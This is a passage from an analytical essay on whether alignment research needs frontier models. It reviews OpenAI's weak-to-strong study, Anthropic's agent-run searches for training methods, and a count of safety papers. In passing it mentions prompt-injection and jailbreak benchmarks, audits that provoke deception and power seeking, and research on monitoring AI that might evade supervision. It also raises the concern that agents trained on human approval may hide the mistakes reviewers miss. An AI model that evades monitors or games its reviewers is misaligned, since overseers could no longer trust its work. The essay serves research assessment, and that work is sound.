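| Concealing uncertainty, social bias | Olmo 7B | Phi 14B | 2 |
| Hallucination | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | 2.7 |
| Privacy violation | Phi 3.8B | Phi 14B | 3.7 |
| Deception | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B | 4.5 |
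| Power seeking | Llama 3B | Phi 14B | 4.7 |

In four of the ten cases, the larger model came from a different family, so the methods do not seem to depend on the quirks of one developer's models. But the differences in size were small compared with the seven orders of magnitude of compute in OpenAI's series. With the same amount of training text, a model 4.7 times larger uses 0.7 orders of magnitude more compute, and in six of the ten cases the larger model was no more than about twice the size. Anthropic does not publish the size of Sonnet 4, but the step up to it from a 4-billion-parameter model was almost certainly much bigger.

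The larger models in the August study were also tested on the same benchmarks as the small ones. Sonnet 4 had new data and a new training system as well. The two studies also had different goals for their methods. In the August study, a method succeeded if it made a model behave better than before, and it did not have to keep a student from repeating a weak supervisor's mistakes.

The August study also suggests an explanation for the Sonnet 4 result other than size. In the main experiments, each method had to do well on three to five benchmarks at once. When Chen and colleagues gave one team of agents a single benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model reads), the best method closed 71% of the gap. On two related benchmarks that the team had not used, it closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other. Similar tests with jailbreaks also found almost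 no transfer.

In April, the agents searched for methods using one chat dataset and one pair of models. Searching across several datasets and pairs might have produced methods more likely to work on Sonnet 4. But the most effective method from April worked on mathematics and coding even though it came from that narrow search, so the narrowness can't fully explain the result on Sonnet 4.

Even the August successes made the model worse at following instructions. According to the first version of the paper, the chosen methods lowered scores for this in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The researchers had rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but their samples were too small to detect moderate damage. They described the chosen methods as "preserving general capability" in the first version and "largely preserving" it in the later one.

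### Searching on the large model itself

A lab can avoid the transfer problem by running the search on the model it wants to improve. Chen and colleagues did this with an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. The agent, a slightly weaker model called Claude Sonnet 5, could choose the training data but not invent new training methods.

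In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 datasets. The best had about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model tries to provoke bad behavior from another. The released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72%.

This shows that agents can find useful training data for a frontier model when they work on it directly. It does not show whether methods found on small models would have worked as well. The 65% may also be somewhat inflated, because the agent chose its data using scores from the same kind of audit.

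The setup resembles weak-to-strong generalization in that a weaker model guided the training of a stronger one. But the two models were almost equal in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

Direct searches don't require a closed model. Chen and colleagues also ran week-long searches on two larger open-weight models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful behavior at once. On Petri's scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer, the average score fell from 6.2 to 4.9 for GLM and from 6.5 to 4.3 for Qwen.

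These searches used far more hardware than the searches on small models. Each had 12 agents with eight processors apiece, or about 16,000 processor-hours in a week. The searches on small models tried about 1,600 methods at half an hour each, or roughly 800 processor-hours of training for all ten behaviors together. The comparison is rough because the smaller figure excludes testing time, but it shows why researchers would like methods to transfer from small models.

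### Would anyone notice a failed transfer?

Anthropic could tell that its method had not worked on Sonnet 4 because it could score the result. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that much alignment research has no such score. They cite the April project as a case where people chose the measure, PGR, and agents only had to raise it.

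They are concerned with tasks that have no clear criteria and that people tend to judge wrongly, such as deciding whether a set of experiments shows that a model is safe. Agents trained on human approval would learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers catch, leaving the ones that reviewers miss.

Anthropic agrees that weak-to-strong training is unusually easy to automate because it has a single objective score. It hopes the methods agents discover there could later be used to train agents for tasks that are harder to judge. Bowkis and colleagues object to this kind of plan in general, because researchers who cannot evaluate performance on a task cannot directly check whether training has carried over to it.

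They suggest practicing on tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't. The non-experts would supervise the agents, and the experts' answers would show whether the training had worked.

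## Does this case support the claim that alignment research needs frontier models?

The case supports the claim only in part. OpenAI's study shows that at least one alignment method can look useless on small models and work well on a frontier model. It does not show that most alignment research needs frontier models, or that researchers have to build the models they use. Both sides can cite the study, because students beat their supervisors at almost every size and the best language result came from GPT-4.

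### What Anthropic and OpenAI claim

The most explicit version of the claim is in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which came out nine months before OpenAI's study. Anthropic writes that it exists largely because it believes safety research on frontier systems is necessary. It accepts that smaller models could be enough in principle, but does not believe they are in practice. It gives four specific reasons:

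- Many of the most serious problems might arise only in systems near human level.
- Many safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic's examples are Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from AI feedback based on written principles, and debate, in which models argue against each other in front of a judge.
- Researchers are worried about future models, so they need to know how methods and models change with scale.
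- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of this will probably have to come from large models.

Anthropic also admits that safety research on large models could speed up the release of dangerous technology, but says that too much caution could leave researchers studying only systems far behind the frontier.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a looser claim the same year in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He wrote that safety and capabilities often have to advance together, and that "our best safety work has come from working with our most capable models". This describes one company's experience, and if its safety researchers mostly use its best models, its best safety work will come from those models whether or not the work needed them.

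*The Checklist*, a later essay on how Anthropic could succeed at AI safety, similarly says that the company's safety work depends "in large part on our access to frontier technology". It says Anthropic could lose that access by running short of computing power or botching a major pretraining run.

### The opposing view

The opposing view is that researchers can do most alignment work with theory or with models well behind the frontier. Some critics add that more capable models bring new risks without helping much to control them. This second claim is separate, and OpenAI's study offers little evidence for or against it.

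Researchers who stay several years behind the frontier also get more capable models every year. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), a survey of active research agendas, notes that a modern model with 8 billion parameters can apparently do more than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 could in 2020.

This side can also cite Burns and colleagues' remark that their setup does not require state-of-the-art models. But the remark covers only the setup, and the findings may differ when both models are small.

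### How well the study fits Anthropic's reasons

The study best supports Anthropic's second reason, that some methods work only on large models. The clearest example is the confidence loss, which helped only large student models.

The case also gives some support to the third reason, about changes with scale, although most of the trends would have appeared in a series of models that stopped well short of GPT-4.

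The study gives little support to the other two reasons. OpenAI's team designed it so they would not have to wait for superhuman systems, and did not test whether large models were dangerous. Their main warning, that human feedback may work poorly for superhuman models, did not depend on results from the largest models.

Supporters of frontier laboratories can also point to talent, money and influence. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay calling for a much larger research effort, counted about seven people on OpenAI's scalable alignment team. The weak-to-strong study had 12 authors, including OpenAI's chief scientist, and the company announced a $10 million grants program alongside it.

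Burns and colleagues presented the work as a new research direction, and other researchers took it up. The 2024 *Shallow review* has a separate entry for weak-to-strong generalization and estimates that 10 to 50 full-time researchers work on it. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) puts the number at 2 to 20. These are rough guesses, since the reviewers spent only about an hour on each entry in 2024.

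A well-funded institute could have offered researchers similar salaries and grants without owning a frontier model. Its work might have attracted less attention, because a GPT-4 result from the company that made ChatGPT was sure to be widely read. But that publicity doesn't show that the experiment needed GPT-4.

The later Anthropic study also supports both sides. Anthropic searched for methods on two small open-weight models but needed Claude Sonnet 4 to check whether one of those methods still worked on a much stronger model.

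### A count of 521 papers and posts

In September 2026, an analysis on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post, tested the claim against published research. It covered 521 papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025, collected from the 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions of the *Shallow review*. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged how much the central result of each one depended on frontier models, using a four-point scale:

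1. The result does not depend on experiments with AI models.
2. Smaller, older or specialized models were enough.
3. Stronger models made the work substantially better, but weaker ones also showed the central result.
4. The result required a frontier model.

The classifier found enough evidence to score 477 of the 521.

| Group | Score 1 or 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scored work | 64.4% | 32.9% | 2.7% |
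| Most cited | 44.8% | 47.9% | 7.3% |
| From frontier laboratories | 47.3% | 46.6% | 6.1% |
| From other known organizations | 70.7% | 28.2% | 1.1% |

The "most cited" group has 96 papers, each with at least 45.8 citations per year since publication. Only 13 of the 477 items scored 4, but seven of them are in this group. Frontier-dependent work is therefore rare but unusually influential, though seven papers are too few to give a precise percentage.

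Scores varied widely by type of research. All 43 theoretical works scored 1 or 2, while 62.5% of the work on evaluations and benchmarks scored 3. Control and monitoring, which studies how to supervise AI systems that might try to evade supervision, had the highest share of frontier-dependent work, at 8.9%. A weak model may not be capable enough to test such methods properly.

The scores are approximate. The analyst scored ten items by hand and agreed with the classifier on five. Every disagreement was between a 2 and a 3, so the exact share of work that stronger models assisted is uncertain. Neither the analyst nor the classifier gave any of the ten a 4, so the check doesn't show whether the classifier can recognize frontier-dependent work.

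In another check, the classifier scored 100 items under different instructions. None received a 4 under the standard instructions, but five did when the instructions favored higher scores. Frontier-dependent work was rare either way, but the 2.7% estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

### How would OpenAI's study have scored?

The OpenAI study is probably not in the dataset. The 2023 review came out before the study, and OpenAI's paper is not among the nine works that the 2024 and 2025 reviews list under weak-to-strong generalization.

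The study would probably have scored 3, because OpenAI's smaller models showed the basic effect and GPT-4 added to it. When scoring by hand, the analyst used a stricter rule, under which a paper gets a 2 if a weaker model is enough to establish its central claim. Someone who considered the confidence loss the central result could defend a 4. A single score can't reflect that the paper has several findings that needed different models.

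The score can also depend on which models the researchers tested. An OpenAI paper on training its o1 model to reason about safety rules received a 4, partly because it did not show the central result on any weaker model. If Burns and colleagues had reported only their GPT-4 results, the classifier might have given their paper a 4 for the same reason, even though EleutherAI later found the basic effect with much smaller models.

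### Why the count cannot settle the question

The analyst presents the figures as a description of published research, not an estimate of frontier models' effect on it. The count cannot show what researchers would have discovered without those models.

If an important question requires finetuning a frontier model and outsiders aren't allowed to do that, they won't publish a paper on it, and laboratories may keep their own work on it private. A low share of papers that depend on frontier models could therefore mean that few questions need those models, or that few researchers have access to them.

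Frontier development also improves models behind the frontier. Companies built the 8-billion-parameter models of 2025 with techniques, and sometimes training text, that came from larger models. If frontier development had stopped in 2020, researchers in 2025 would have had much worse small models. The scale doesn't count this benefit, because it measures only whether researchers needed the best model of their time. A 2025 paper that used an 8-billion-parameter model therefore counts as evidence that weaker models are enough.

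The papers are also not independent. EleutherAI's replication would presumably score 2, because its models were small. But EleutherAI took the question, the basic design and the confidence loss from a study that used GPT-4. Each follow-up like this adds to the count for small models, even if it would not exist without the original study.

Citation counts are similarly ambiguous evidence. Frontier laboratories produced 36.3% of the work with known affiliations but 52.0% of the highly cited work. Their access to better models may have led to more important results, but their work may also be cited more because they are famous and employ well-known researchers.

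A more direct test would be to repeat the 13 frontier-dependent studies with weaker models, as outsiders did with weak-to-strong generalization. If most of the results held up, the true share of frontier-dependent work would be lower than 2.7%. The test would still miss the questions that nobody outside the laboratories could study.

### Was the study itself a good advertisement for frontier access?

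The case for frontier access is weaker if OpenAI mostly rediscovered what researchers already knew. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, welcomed the study in *AI 43 Functional Discoveries* but called himself "underwhelmed". He was skeptical of the whole approach, though he hoped concrete experiments would expose its flaws early.

Machine-learning researchers had studied unreliable labels for years before OpenAI's study. Burns and colleagues compare their confidence loss to a 2004 method by Yves Grandvalet and Yoshua Bengio, which rewards a classifier for making confident predictions on unlabeled data. An even closer precedent is a 2014 method by Scott Reed and colleagues, which trains a model on a mixture of the noisy label and the model's own prediction. Reed's team called this "bootstrapping", but it is unrelated to OpenAI's bootstrapping through models of increasing size.

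Researchers had also trained students that were at least as capable as their teachers. In a 2020 study by Qizhe Xie and colleagues, an image classifier labeled a large collection of photographs, and a second classifier of equal or greater size learned from those labels. The second classifier then became the teacher for the next round. None of this work needed a frontier language model.

Burns and colleagues explain how their experiment differs from Xie's. Xie's students started from random parameters and also learned from correct labels, while OpenAI's were pretrained and learned only from a weak model's labels. A weak model's mistakes depend on the question, which makes them harder to correct than random ones. OpenAI also wanted a much larger gap between teacher and student, like a third-grader teaching a twelfth-grader. Only this last difference requires a very capable student, since even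 a small model can be pretrained and make systematic mistakes.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum page for the paper by Burns and colleagues also questioned the purpose of the experiment. The commenter argued that people who could not understand a superhuman model's options would be labeling them almost at random, and would surely stop. They could instead train the model to follow instructions on tasks they do understand, then tell it what they want. This alternative may support the claim that alignment research needs frontier models. In OpenAI's experiments, prompting worked well only for the largest models, so a fair test in 2023 would have needed a student near the frontier.

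A harsher criticism would be that the study is safety-washing, which means presenting work as progress on safety mainly to improve a company's image. OpenAI's announcement is the part most open to this criticism. In it, Burns and colleagues write that a GPT-2-level model can "elicit most of GPT-4's capabilities", but the result behind that claim covers only yes-or-no questions.

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher who posts on LessWrong as scasper, similarly argues that frontier companies focus on alignment out of proportion to its usefulness, and that progress on alignment also speeds up AI development. He credits Anthropic's interpretability researchers with explaining how much remains to be done, but thinks their broad claims help create the false impression that the problem is solved. He was not discussing OpenAI's study, but his criticism of broad claims fits its announcement well.

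The paper itself is easier to defend. OpenAI published its poor results on ChatGPT's preference data and warned about the training method behind its main product. A company interested only in its image would have had little reason to publish either. Burns and colleagues also call their methods "proofs-of-concept" and don't recommend deploying them.

The results weren't obvious from the earlier research either, since most of the established techniques the team tried brought no improvement. The confidence loss was an old idea, but nobody could have known from the earlier papers that its effect would depend on the student's size.

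### Using, building and finetuning a frontier model

An experiment needs a frontier model if a weaker model would give a different result. It doesn't matter who trained the model. If OpenAI had given an outside team the same models and enough computing power, that team could have run the same experiments without building its own models.

Researchers need to pretrain a model themselves only if they want to change the pretraining, for instance by removing all text related to a task, and they can often run such experiments on small models. OpenAI knew which chess games were in GPT-4's pretraining data and had smaller models trained on the same data, but a developer can share both smaller models and information about the data with outside researchers.

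Permission is a separate obstacle. OpenAI's paid finetuning service, for example, did not let outsiders use the confidence loss. OpenAI could have removed this obstacle with existing technology by letting selected researchers run their own training code on its computers. Researchers can train an open-weight model without the developer's cooperation if they have the hardware.

Anthropic sometimes conflates the need to use large models with the need to build them. In *Core views on AI safety*, it calls for an institution that can "work with large models", which an outside group with enough access could do. In *The Checklist*, access depends on Anthropic's own success in building models. The first position leads to the second only if other developers won't give safety researchers the access they need. That was a reasonable assumption about GPT-4 in 2023, but it is about company policy, not what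 the research requires.

Open-weight models weaken the argument for building more capable models, though someone still has to build capable ones. By the end of 2024, about a year after OpenAI published its study, outsiders could download a model roughly equal to GPT-4. That delay matters more if superhuman systems arrive soon. OpenAI had given itself four years to solve the problem of aligning such systems, so waiting for an open-weight equivalent would have used up about a quarter of that time.
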